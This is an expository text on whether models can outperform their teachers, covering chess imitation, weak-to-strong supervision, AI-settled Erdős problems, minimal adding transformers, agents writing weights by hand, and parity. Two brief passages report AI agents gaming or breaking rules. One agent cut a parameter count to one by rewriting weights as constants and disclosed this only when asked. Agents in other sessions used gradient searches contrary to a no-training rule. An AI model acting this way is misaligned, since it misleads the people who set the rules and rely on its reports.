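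Real chess violates one of the assumptions. After about move 15, nearly every position in the data is new, so the network has no votes to combine unless it treats similar positions alike. The 1000-cap model's individual moves do fit the voting account, however. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. It raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, but by much more in a few positions. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if voting mainly removed occasional blunders.

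The explanation for the failure at 1500 is more speculative. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does the same. In common positions, the players' moves varied less as the rating cap rose. This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because the comparison covers three datasets and mostly openings and endgames. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a model's success at removing human errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert.

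### Three ways to beat a teacher

Majority voting fails when most of the people who write about a subject share a misconception. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish averaging out errors from two other ways a model might do better than its sources. They trained language models on simple factual sentences that simulated experts wrote about invented people and places, so that earlier training could not help.

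In a test of averaging, each expert had a random share of the true facts and random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Averaging can work with experts this inaccurate because their wrong answers are scattered, so the correct answer may be the most common one even when four in five experts get it wrong.

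Combining different teachers' knowledge works even when they share errors, provided that they write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's. Each scores 60% on a test split evenly between the fields. If 90% of the text in each field comes from the person who knows it, a model that samples at temperature 1 is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of the time. The earlier proof that sampling at temperature 1 can't beat the best teacher doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every teacher writes equally often about everything. In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts could be nearly perfect if there were enough experts and they kept to their subjects.

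Generalising to new cases was much harder. For example, the model had to name the city where a person's employer has its headquarters, when one expert knew the employer, another knew the location, and none knew both. The model had learned the single facts almost perfectly, and its training included up to 80,000 examples of two-step questions that one expert could answer alone. On questions that required combining facts from different experts, it scored 34%, against 20% for a simple guessing rule. Varying the wording of the single facts raised this to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step (the employer's name) before answering, it scored over 60%. The shortfall was therefore partly a run-time limit, since the model had both facts in its weights but often couldn't connect them without writing out that step. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme leaves out the discovery of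 skills that no teacher has.

### Predicting text and writing it

These experiments test what a model learns from its teachers' answers. A different argument, made by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, starts from the difficulty of the training task. (GPTs are OpenAI's family of language models.) Yudkowsky argued that the difficulty of predicting all the text on the Internet is not limited by the intelligence of the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can take more skill than writing it.

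In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky concluded that predicting human text is harder than being human. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The writer of "8,633, 89, 97" only has to pick two primes and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict the 89. Nobody knows a feasible way to do that when the primes are large. The difficulty comes from the order of the text, as it did for the networks that Finzi and colleagues trained on chess games with the final board first. Other text is hard to predict for other reasons. To predict a news article, a model has to foresee events that the journalist only had to report. People also spend hours polishing a paragraph, while the model has a fixed number of steps for each word.

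Commenters on the essay replied that the lowest possible training score is a poor guide to the score a particular system will reach, which depends on its architecture and limits. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't factor large numbers, which supports their point. Others defended the essay as an answer to one specific claim, that models must stop at human level because humans wrote the data. To answer that claim, the essay only has to show that the objective keeps rewarding improvement past human level. This defence seems right, but it means the argument removes only one reason to expect a ceiling. Whether a given network gets past human level still depends on what its architecture can represent and what it learns in training.

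A model can also be skilled at prediction without showing that skill in its output. A perfect predictor of 1000-rated chess players would predict exactly when they blunder, and at temperature 1 it would reproduce the blunders. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who can guess someone's mistakes and act them out without being equally prone to them. Sampling at low temperature removes the mistakes that most of the players avoid, but it doesn't reveal whatever else the network may have learned in order to predict the players' moves.

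### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran a related experiment at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They trained strong language models on answers from weaker ones, and the strong models usually outperformed the weaker models that had supplied the answers. GPT-4, trained on answers from a GPT-2-level model with an added training term that favoured GPT-4's own confident answers, came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. The result is weaker evidence about imitation than the chess experiment, because the chess models learned everything from weak players, whereas GPT-4 had already been trained on a vast amount of text. The weak answers mostly had to bring out abilities it already had.

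Later theory explains when a student improves on a single teacher. Suppose the true values at x = 1 and x = 2 are 1 and 2, and a teacher gives 1.5 for both. The teacher's squared error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The student can only represent straight lines through the origin, and its best fit to the teacher's labels is y = 0.9x, which gives 0.9 and 1.8. The student's squared error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. The squared disagreement between student and teacher is 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45, which equals the reduction in squared error.

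The student does better here because the truth is a line through the origin and the teacher's mistakes are not. A student flexible enough to fit any labels would copy the mistakes too, so it would neither disagree with the teacher nor improve on it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a similar result for models that output probabilities. Under certain assumptions, the student beats the teacher by at least the amount they disagree. The paper's bounds also imply that a poor teacher limits the student, and that too much training on the teacher's labels makes the student overfit to them.

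### Open mathematical problems

Somebody already knew the answers in all these experiments. Open problems in mathematics are a stronger test of whether human text sets a ceiling, because nobody has written down the solutions. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about unit distances. In August the company published further results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. There was some reason for caution, because none of the ten had been peer reviewed (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The same article recalled that an OpenAI executive had claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Erdős, when the model had in fact found solutions already in print.

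Announcements like these also leave out how often a model fails. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore fixed the problems in advance in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It got one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and four other recent models settled none. Astra settled three more in further attempts with larger budgets. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

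One of those three dates from 1931. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every selection of numbers has a different sum. The same is true of {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some sets go below it.

The count has risen quickly since then. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026. This includes solutions from anyone, with or without AI. Many of them came from a single release on 6 October, when OpenAI published hundreds of results from an internal model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the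 company's premium chatbot.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined that release a few days later. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published papers on 372 of them. It claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or roughly 6% of all the problems. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372, though nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

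Epoch AI notes that the published training cutoffs of the models it tested all came before any of the 17 solutions, so the models can't have copied them. The ideas may still not be new, because Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solutions to open problems often recombine known techniques, and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. The most striking paper in the October release is about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out. It rules out zeros in a region where nobody could exclude them before, yet Leech and colleagues report that it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Combining methods in this way resembles the two-step questions, where the model had to join facts from different experts, but is far harder.

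The mathematical results are good evidence that human text doesn't cap what the whole process of training and running a model can achieve. They don't isolate the effect of imitation, because the models had also gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. In Epoch AI's tests, the models could also write and run programs, search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, and revise a proof until Lean accepted it.

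A proof checker can also identify a correct proof that is too rare to win a majority vote. If a model produces a correct proof in 2% of its attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof in 200 independent attempts is about 98%, and the checker will pick it out. Measuring how much imitation contributes would require testing a base model, which has only learned to predict text, on the same problems with the same checker. All five models in the benchmark had gone through further training.

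## Arithmetic in a transformer: weights set by hand and weights found by training

A model's failures at addition are easier to diagnose than its failures at proving theorems. Schoolchildren learn a complete procedure for addition, so people can write that procedure into a network's weights by hand and compare the result with what training finds in a network of the same type. Nobody knows what good weights for proving theorems would look like, so when a model fails at an open problem, it is hard to tell whether the cause is its architecture, its training or its data.

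### The three jobs in a sum

To work out 476 + 358 on paper, we match up the digits by place (6 with 8, 7 with 5, 4 with 3), add each column, and carry. The units give 6 + 8 = 14, so we write 4 and carry 1. The tens give 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. The hundreds give 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 834.

A transformer reads the sum as a row of tokens, which here are single characters. It turns each token into a list of numbers that encodes the character and its position, then passes these lists through its layers. Each layer has attention heads and a feedforward block. The attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head gives that position and every earlier one a score s, converts the scores into shares e^s / Σe^s, and uses the shares as weights to average information from those positions. The feedforward block is a small network with one hidden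 layer, much like the XOR network, and it processes each position separately. After the last layer, the transformer gives every possible next token a probability. The program running it uses these probabilities to choose a token, adds that token to the row, and runs the transformer again.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who maintains a public contest for small adding networks, matches each job to one of these parts. Attention aligns the digits, the feedforward block adds the columns, and writing the answer one token at a time handles carrying, because the network can read the digits it has already written.

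How hard it is to carry depends on the order in which the model writes the digits. If it writes the answer to 476 + 358 with the lowest digit first (4, then 3, then 8), it can always work out the carry from the column it has just finished. If it writes 834 in the usual order, it has to know whether the tens carry before it writes the 8. Here it only needs to look one column ahead, because 7 + 5 is already more than 9. In 476 + 328 = 804, the tens add up to exactly 9, so they carry only if the units do. A column starts a carry if its digits add up to 10 or more, passes one on if they add up to 9, and stops it if they add up to 8 or less. When many columns in a row add up to 9, the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the inputs.

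### The smallest adders

The goal of the contest, AdderBoard, is to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. It grew out of an experiment in which Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents (language models that write and run programs) to train such a network. Anthropic's Claude Code trained one with 6,080 parameters, and OpenAI's Codex trained one with 1,644. The contest now tests entries on 10,000 random sums and ten difficult ones, such as sums with very long carries.

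The rules are meant to make the network itself do the arithmetic. The network must use attention and produce its answer one token at a time, and the code around it must be able to run a different task when given different weights. Size is the number of distinct parameters, so a value used in several places counts once. Learned position encodings count toward size, but fixed sinusoidal ones don't. People may set the weights by hand or train them with any method that would also work on other models and data.

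In April 2026, the smallest entry with hand-set weights had 10 parameters and the smallest trained entry had 62. Both got every test sum right. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026; Claude is Anthropic's language model) describes a trained network with 57 parameters that also made no mistakes. Smaller trained networks may exist, because the investment firm Paradigm runs a separate contest for trained adders only (Paradigm, *About the Addition Competition*).

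In October 2026, the hand-set record fell to five weights. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, reports that an AI agent designed the network in eight minutes from the contest's rules and chose its weights without training. The network passed the contest's test program three times, with different random sums each time.

The five-parameter design works because its digit layout repeats at the same interval as its position signal. Each number takes up ten positions, lowest digit first, followed by a zero, so digits with the same place value are 11 positions apart. The fixed wave that marks position also repeats every 11 positions, so a head that attends to one point on the wave selects exactly the digits of one column. One head fetches the current column, and the other fetches the previous column together with the digit that the network wrote for it.

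These are enough to work out the carry. Suppose the previous column's digits add up to s and a carry c came into it. The digit written there was s + c if the column didn't carry, and s + c − 10 if it did. Subtracting that digit from s gives 0 or −1 without a carry, and 9 or 10 with one, so a threshold can separate the two cases. Here is the procedure applied to 476 + 358.

| Column | Sum of its digits | Previous column: sum minus digit written | Carry | Total | Digit written |
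|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 6 + 8 = 14 | none | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Tens | 7 + 5 = 12 | 14 − 4 = 10 | 1 | 13 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 3 = 7 | 12 − 3 = 9 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Thousands | 0 + 0 = 0 | 7 − 8 = −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network finds the total's last digit by mapping each unit to a tenth of a turn around a circle. A total of 13 is 1.3 turns, which ends at the same point as 3. Each candidate digit k gets the score cos(2π(total − k)/10), which is highest for the correct digit. The five parameters are the size of the turn, the sharpness of attention, the sharpness and threshold of the carry test, and a factor of 2 that turns the average of two digits into their sum.

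The 57-parameter network learned all its weights from random starting values, but much of its architecture came from people and from earlier trained networks. Zarechnev and Claude started with a design of 242 parameters and shrank it in twelve steps. They looked for regularities in the trained weights and built these into the next architecture. For example, one version placed the ten digits along an ellipse and learned the ellipse's shape. After training, the two axes differed by only 0.5%, so the next version used a circle, which saved a parameter.

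### What the gap measures

Hand-set weights prove that an architecture can represent addition, even if no training method would find them. A trained entry shows that training can also find weights that work. The gap between the two records is therefore a rough measure of how much extra capacity training needs.

Part of the explanation is that a person setting weights by hand can use very sharp thresholds. The carry test in the five-parameter design is close to a switch, so a small change in a weight usually makes almost no difference to the output, and backpropagation gives little indication of which way to adjust the weight. According to Zarechnev and Claude, their trained network uses softer thresholds, which take more parameters to approximate the same behaviour.

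The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Zarechnev and Claude put it at a factor of 1.43 because they compared their trained network with hand-set designs of 36 to 40 parameters. Comparing the same network with the five-parameter design gives a factor of 11.4. Both records are only the best anyone has managed so far, and either could fall again.

The trained record also fell from 6,080 to 57 parameters largely because people improved the architectures, so 57 is not a fixed property of gradient descent. In one of the twelve steps, Zarechnev and Claude borrowed a rotation from a hand-set design. They could not plan the steps in advance, because constraints that ruined training in one version were harmless in another. Sharing one set of scaling weights across the network left a 170-parameter version at 61.5% accuracy, but did no harm once the network was smaller.

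The rules for counting parameters weaken the comparison further. In the five-parameter design, the wave that repeats every 11 positions does most of the digit alignment, but it isn't counted as a parameter. *TinyAdder*, a hand-set design with 36 parameters, counts zero for copying a value directly and one for sending the same value to many places. In a later session of Ganesan's project, an agent lowered the count to one by rewriting four of the weights as constants in the program. The agent disclosed this loophole when asked about possible objections, and Ganesan's stricter count put the total back at five. Ganesan also gives the previous record as either 6 or 10, depending on whether one accepts a disputed entry.

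Parameters also differ in how much information they hold. The 36-parameter design keeps the digits in their usual order and has a head give each digit ten times the attention of the digit after it, so the head's average is proportional to the number the digits spell. This saves a great deal of machinery, but the network must then hold an eleven-digit number in one value. Near ten billion, 32-bit arithmetic can represent numbers only in steps of 1,024, so the design uses 64-bit arithmetic. Its 36 parameters therefore take up 2,304 bits, while the trained network's 57 parameters take up 1,824 at 32 bits each. This doesn't make the trained network simpler, since many hand-set weights have simple values, but the comparison shows that a parameter count alone is a poor measure of complexity.

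### How training finds an adder

The 57-parameter network takes about five minutes to train on one graphics chip, and the ability to add appears suddenly. In a typical run of this family of networks, after about 20,000 steps the network gets 50 to 70% of individual digits right but almost no complete sums. The share of complete sums it gets right then jumps from 0 to over 90% within a few thousand steps. Researchers call such late, sudden improvement grokking.

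Whether training succeeds depends on the examples. With an earlier recipe, in which a moderate share of the examples had long carries, about one random start in ten succeeded. Zarechnev and Claude then raised that share to 80% and lowered it again on a fixed schedule, and all three starts they tried succeeded. The two recipes used almost the same architecture (75 parameters in one and 74 in the other), so the difference in success rate probably came from what training could find.

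Long carries need this special treatment because random sums hardly ever contain them. The digits of a random column add up to 10 or more 45% of the time and to exactly 9 10% of the time, so the probability that a carry starts in the units column and passes through all nine others is 0.45 × 0.1⁹, or about one in 2 billion. In testing, an adder that failed whenever a carry had to pass through three or more columns in a row would still get about 99.7% of random ten-digit sums right, easily enough to meet AdderBoard's accuracy threshold.

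Researchers understand learned circuits best for modular addition, which has no carries. Addition modulo p works like a clock, because after p − 1 the count returns to 0. In the standard experiment, which *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) repeats, p is 113. The network trains on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and has to answer the rest. Neel Nanda and colleagues, who set up this version of the experiment, took their trained network apart and found that it was doing trigonometry. It had learned to represent each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a few frequencies w, each a multiple of 2π/113, and to combine them using identities such as

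cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

The network then scored each candidate answer c with a weighted sum of terms cos(w(a + b − c)), all of which are largest when c is the correct answer. With the lowest frequency alone, the correct answer's neighbours would get 0.998 of its score, which is too close to separate them reliably, but the higher frequencies widen the gap. Mathematicians call a description in terms of such waves a Fourier representation. The five-parameter design uses the same idea with a circle of ten digits, which an agent chose deliberately, whereas gradient descent arrived at the trained network's several circles without being given any.

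Language models, which learn arithmetic from text that is mostly about other things, seem to use a less tidy mixture of methods. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that these models also add with trigonometry, and that they represent numbers along a helix, which combines a position on a line with a position on a circle. Other researchers have described a "bag of heuristics", meaning many partial rules that together usually produce the right answer. One unit might respond when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when it has a certain remainder after division. These descriptions can both be right, since a model could use circles for some of its rules. Even a network that only does addition may use several procedures. *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, from 2024, examined a trained one-layer network and found that it handled the digits in parallel, with different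 algorithms for the first, middle and last digits of the answer.

### Learning the last step first

A pupil who learns column addition starts with the units, because every later column depends on them. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained transformers with about 10 million parameters to add four numbers below 1,000, and measured the error on each digit of the answer during training. The transformers instead learned the thousands digit first and the units last. Making them write the units first did not change this order, and it slowed learning.

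Zhao and colleagues explain the order by what a network can learn about each digit from the examples. When two random three-digit numbers are added, a first number that begins with 9 makes a large answer likely, so a network can start to guess the answer's leading digit from a single input digit. It can't guess the last digit this way, because if the first number ends in 6 and the second is unknown, all ten final digits are equally likely. The mutual information between the first number's last digit and the answer's is therefore zero.

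Knowing whether the units carry narrows down the answer's last digit. If the first number ends in 6 and the units carry, the second number must end in 4 or more, so the answer ends in a digit from 0 to 5. If the units don't carry, the answer ends in 6, 7, 8 or 9. Once a network has partly learned the higher digits, it has some information about whether the columns below them carried, which makes the lower digits easier to learn. Zhao and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for their four-number sums.

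They also tested the explanation by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. The networks largely failed to learn the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of steps. The random digits might have disrupted training, so in another run they left the answers correct but did not score the thousands digit. The other three digits still had error rates near 90%, about what guessing would produce. This is fairly strong evidence that learning the lower digits depends on learning the higher ones first, at least in this set-up. It doesn't show how the networks represent the carry internally, which Zhao and colleagues did not measure directly.

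Networks that learn several skills at once can also make mistakes that would be unlikely for a person following the rules. When Zhao and colleagues trained networks to sort four numbers, the networks sometimes mixed up digits from similar inputs. Given 4821 and 4837, for example, this error would produce 4827 and 4831, neither of which is in the list. These errors became more common when the test examples differed from the training examples. Zhao and colleagues report similar patterns in larger models and in models that write out intermediate steps.

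### Agents that write weights

Until recently, setting weights by hand was practical only for very small networks and simple tasks. AI agents have made it less laborious. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write every weight of a small transformer for 17 tasks. The agents were allowed to test and revise a network, but not to train it in any way.

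With Claude Opus 5.5, the agents reached 100% on new examples of all 13 tasks that have a known algorithm, including sorting, multiplication and finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. They then shrank their networks to a median of 166 parameters. They mostly translated textbook methods into weights. For the greatest common divisor, the network replaces a pair of numbers (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)) until one of them is 0. Starting from 18 and 12, it gets (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and (6, 0), so the answer is 6. The network repeats a block of three hidden units 1,000 times, the number of repetitions that 999 and 1 require, so it works for three-digit numbers but would stop too early on some larger ones.

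The agents did worse on four language tasks, for which nobody knows a complete procedure. The best network for judging whether film reviews were positive used 1,515 word patterns that the agent had written and a rule that reverses praise after a word like "not". It did much better than always giving the most common answer. At deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, the agents' networks did worse than always giving the most common answer. Writing weights seems to work very well when the writer already knows how to solve the problem, and otherwise to run into the same difficulty as writing an ordinary program.

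Adding a new ability to an existing language model is harder, because the new weights have to work with whatever the old weights compute and must not disturb them. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues showed that language models could read and edit another network's weights. They named the general practice weight-space programming, but noted that their edit removed an obstacle to a skill the network already had. In work on WeightBench, a benchmark for agents that edit weights, Marasini and colleagues found that agents don't distinguish between a blocked ability and a missing one. So anyone who claims to have added an ability needs to show that the model lacked it before.

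### Multiplication written into a language model

Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, tested this on small open models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion. An agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 in the main experiments, could inspect a model's weights and add new attention heads and feedforward units to its existing layers. Each group of additions normally had a gate, a number that multiplies the group's output. The agent designed the gates to be exactly zero unless the input contained a trigger, such as the fixed wording of a multiplication question, so the additions should contribute nothing on other text. The original weights stayed the same in 54 of the 55 official sessions that produced a result.

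The agent was not allowed to use backpropagation on the model or fit any weight to example answers. In each session it could run the model 50 times, with up to 512 questions each time. For multiplication, it could only run questions with numbers of up to six digits. It could also ask for the model's accuracy at each length on a set of questions with up to 20 digits, but it never saw those questions. Before the sessions began, Rivadeneira Quintero fixed the test questions, the criteria for success and the sentences that would report each outcome. A separate program ran the final test once.

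One of the addition circuits shows what the agents wrote. It consists of 330 hidden units and 90 heads spread over six layers.

1. A head checks that the word "Reply" stands at the expected place in the question.
2. Other heads measure how long the numbers are.
3. Heads in the next layer use this length to fetch the two digits of the current column.
4. Two more layers work out which of the nearby columns start a carry and which pass one on.
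5. The last layer adds the two digits and the carry, and raises the score of the resulting digit.

The agent writes the algorithm, using the existing model's tokens and its way of marking positions. All ten addition circuits that agents wrote in official sessions were correct on every test sum of up to 30 digits, although the agents could only run the model on numbers of up to 12 digits. For multiplication, all five official sessions with each model produced a circuit that answered every test question correctly.

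Rivadeneira Quintero compared these circuits with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to train an existing model that takes little compute. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains a correction BA, so that the layer uses W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The LoRA models trained on 25,600 practice examples, the most that an agent could have put through the model in its 50 runs.

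| Task | Model | Agent-written weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 1–12 digits | Qwen | 100% | 91.5% |
| Addition, 13–20 digits | Qwen | 100% | 13.0% |
| Addition, 21–30 digits | Qwen | 100% | 0.0% |
| Multiplication, lengths missing from the original model | Qwen | 100% | 1.3% |
| Multiplication, lengths missing from the original model | Gemma | 100% | 2.1% |
| Logic puzzles about liars, usual wording | Qwen | 100% | 99.9% |
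| Logic puzzles about liars, new wording | Qwen | 100% | 55.8% |

The multiplication rows cover lengths at which the original model was almost always wrong when it answered directly. Qwen also failed at these lengths when it could write out intermediate steps before its answer (a chain of thought).

The agents also wrote circuits for six of the 24 tasks in a version of BIG-Bench Hard, a widely used set of reasoning tests. In one task, several people swap objects and the model has to say who ends up with what. Even with the algorithm in its instructions, Qwen got only 38% of the easiest version right, compared with 33% for guessing. With the agents' circuits it scored about 99%. Combining the circuits in one model raised Qwen's overall score from 19.95 to 41.05, above the 35.01 of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Gemma's score rose from 10.25 to 32.86.

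The combined models did no better on the other 18 tasks in the set. On about a million tokens of unrelated text, their predictions were identical to the original models' at the same numerical precision. These results are good evidence that the gates worked, but they also show that a small model can outscore a much larger one on a well-known benchmark without becoming generally more capable.

### How far the result goes

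The circuits respond to a narrow range of wordings. An early circuit for the swapping task was exact on its own examples but scored 25 to 31% when the sentences were constructed differently. Later agents knew that the final test would include new constructions, and most of their circuits passed. The combined Gemma model still dropped to 78.3% on reworded questions about following directions. The addition circuit wouldn't help with sums inside ordinary word problems, because nothing there triggers it. Rivadeneira Quintero estimated that even a perfect calculator for addition and subtraction would raise Qwen's score on one set of hard word problems only from 23.5% to 28.25%.

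Another weakness of the addition circuits is that they check for carries over a limited number of columns, so a long enough run of columns that each add up to 9 can cause a wrong answer. The run needed is five to eight columns, depending on the circuit. There are nine such columns in the sum 4444444446 + 5555555554, which a few lines of ordinary code would compute correctly. Even a run of five occurs in only about one in 4,000 random 30-digit sums, which explains how all ten circuits could pass a test of 3,000 sums each.

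Five of the 50 official sessions after the addition experiment reached the 12-hour limit without producing anything. Four of the 45 finished circuits slightly affected other abilities. In Gemma, no multiplication circuit worked alongside the circuits for swapped objects. When Rivadeneira Quintero moved the five multiplication circuits for Qwen to a laptop with a different type of graphics chip, three no longer worked on the example he tried.

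The comparison with LoRA needs even more care. Both methods get the same number of runs, but the agents already knew how to multiply and had a manual of designs and advice from earlier sessions, including a working design for multiplication. A LoRA model has to infer the method from examples. The manual gave no design for two of the benchmark tasks, so the agents had to invent their own circuits for those. The agents had also been told to expect new wordings, whereas the LoRA models learned only from the practice questions. On the usual wording, LoRA did about as well as the agents' circuits on most of the benchmark tasks.

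The agents added heads and hidden units and did some of the arithmetic in 64-bit precision, whereas a LoRA correction only changes the weights of existing units. Some of LoRA's failure at long multiplication could therefore come from limits on what the unenlarged network can represent, rather than on what training can find. Rivadeneira Quintero also notes that LoRA is not the best training method for longer numbers. Other researchers have trained transformers to handle sums longer than those in their training data, for example by marking each digit's place within its number.

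An audit of the agents' work qualifies the claim that they trained nothing. In 21 of the 55 sessions, the agents set some constants by a small numerical search, and 13 of these searches followed gradients, contrary to the wording of the rule. According to the audit, none of the searches used the answers to any examples, so the multiplication result still supports the main claim that a language model can gain an ability without being fitted to examples of it.

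The paper is a preprint by a single author, Rivadeneira Quintero. He used Claude Code to produce the circuits, draft the text and write much of the testing software. The precautions against selective reporting are unusually thorough, but outsiders can't yet repeat the test because he plans to release the code and test questions only after a journal or conference accepts the paper.

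## Parity and step-by-step computation: what no weights can do and what training fails to find

When LoRA failed at long multiplication, nobody could say whether the original network had no suitable weights or training had failed to find them. Researchers can separate these two explanations on a simpler problem, parity. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. A person can work it out with one bit of memory, which starts at 0 and flips at every 1. For 1011, the memory is 1 after the first bit, 1 after the second, 0 after the third and 1 after the fourth, so the parity is 1.

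XOR is the parity of two bits, and the hand-set XOR network extends to strings of any fixed length n. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, describe a version that Rumelhart and colleagues published in 1986. It has n hidden units, each of which adds up all the input bits. Their thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to n − 0.5, so a string with k ones turns on the first k units. The output unit weights them 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, and has a threshold of 0.5. For 1011, the hidden units are 1, 1, 1, 0 and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the output is 1. Changing the 0 in the string to a 1 would bring the sum down to 0. Rumelhart and colleagues also showed that a network of this kind can learn parity from random starting weights.

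### When only some of the bits count

Parity is much harder to learn when it depends on an unknown subset of the bits. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) picked a random subset of the d input bits and trained a network to output its parity. The network had a hidden layer of 10d units, more than enough to compute the parity of any subset. Accuracy after a given amount of training fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing.

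The examples contain plenty of information about the subset. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, point out that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous equations, needs only a number of examples proportional to d. Suppose there are three bits, and let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be 1 for the bits that count and 0 for the others. Each example gives an equation in which only odd and even matter:

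- Input 110 has parity 1, so v₁ + v₂ is odd.
- Input 011 has parity 1, so v₂ + v₃ is odd.
- Input 111 has parity 0, so v₁ + v₂ + v₃ is even.

The first and third equations give v₃ = 1. The second then gives v₂ = 0, and the first gives v₁ = 1. The hidden subset is therefore the first and third bits.

Gradient training instead looks for small changes that slightly improve the score. The parities of two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess that is right about 29 of 30 bits scores no better than one that is wrong about all of them.

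Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let H be a collection of possible target functions that are uncorrelated with each other, as parities are. Let F_h(w) be the training objective, averaged over all inputs, when the target is h and the weights are w. If h is drawn at random from H, then

E‖∇F_h(w) − E∇F_h′(w)‖² ≤ G(w)² / |H|.

The left-hand side measures how much the gradient depends on the target. G(w)² bounds the average squared size of the derivative of the network's output with respect to its weights, and |H| is the number of candidate targets. With 30 bits there are 2³⁰ subsets, about a billion, so the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically no larger than G(w)/32,768, and the gradient points in almost the same direction whichever subset is the target.

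The proof for squared error starts with the gradient, which is the average of (p − h)g, where p is the network's output and g is its derivative with respect to the weights. The target h affects the gradient only through the average of hg, which is the correlation between h and g. When functions are uncorrelated with each other, their squared correlations with any one function can't add up to more than that function's mean square. So if there are a billion uncorrelated candidates for h, a typical one has very little correlation with g. The argument holds for every architecture, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't help.

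An exact gradient still contains the tiny difference, so gradient descent need not fail. The impossibility proofs therefore assume some error in the gradient, though the error that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume is far smaller than the rounding error of ordinary hardware. Kim and Suzuki correct an earlier statement of one such theorem to say that it holds only for certain worst-case errors, not for every error of that size.

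Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, show how much the details of training matter. They prove that after training with random noise of size σ in the gradients, the share of wrong answers is at least

1/2 − (J/σ)(1/m + C)^(1/4).

Here m is the number of examples that each gradient averages over. C is the average squared correlation between two randomly drawn targets, which is 2⁻ⁿ for parities of n bits. J adds up the gradients from a training run on random labels, so it doesn't depend on the target. The bound rules out nothing when m is 1, but when m is very large and C is tiny, it is close to 1/2, the accuracy of guessing.

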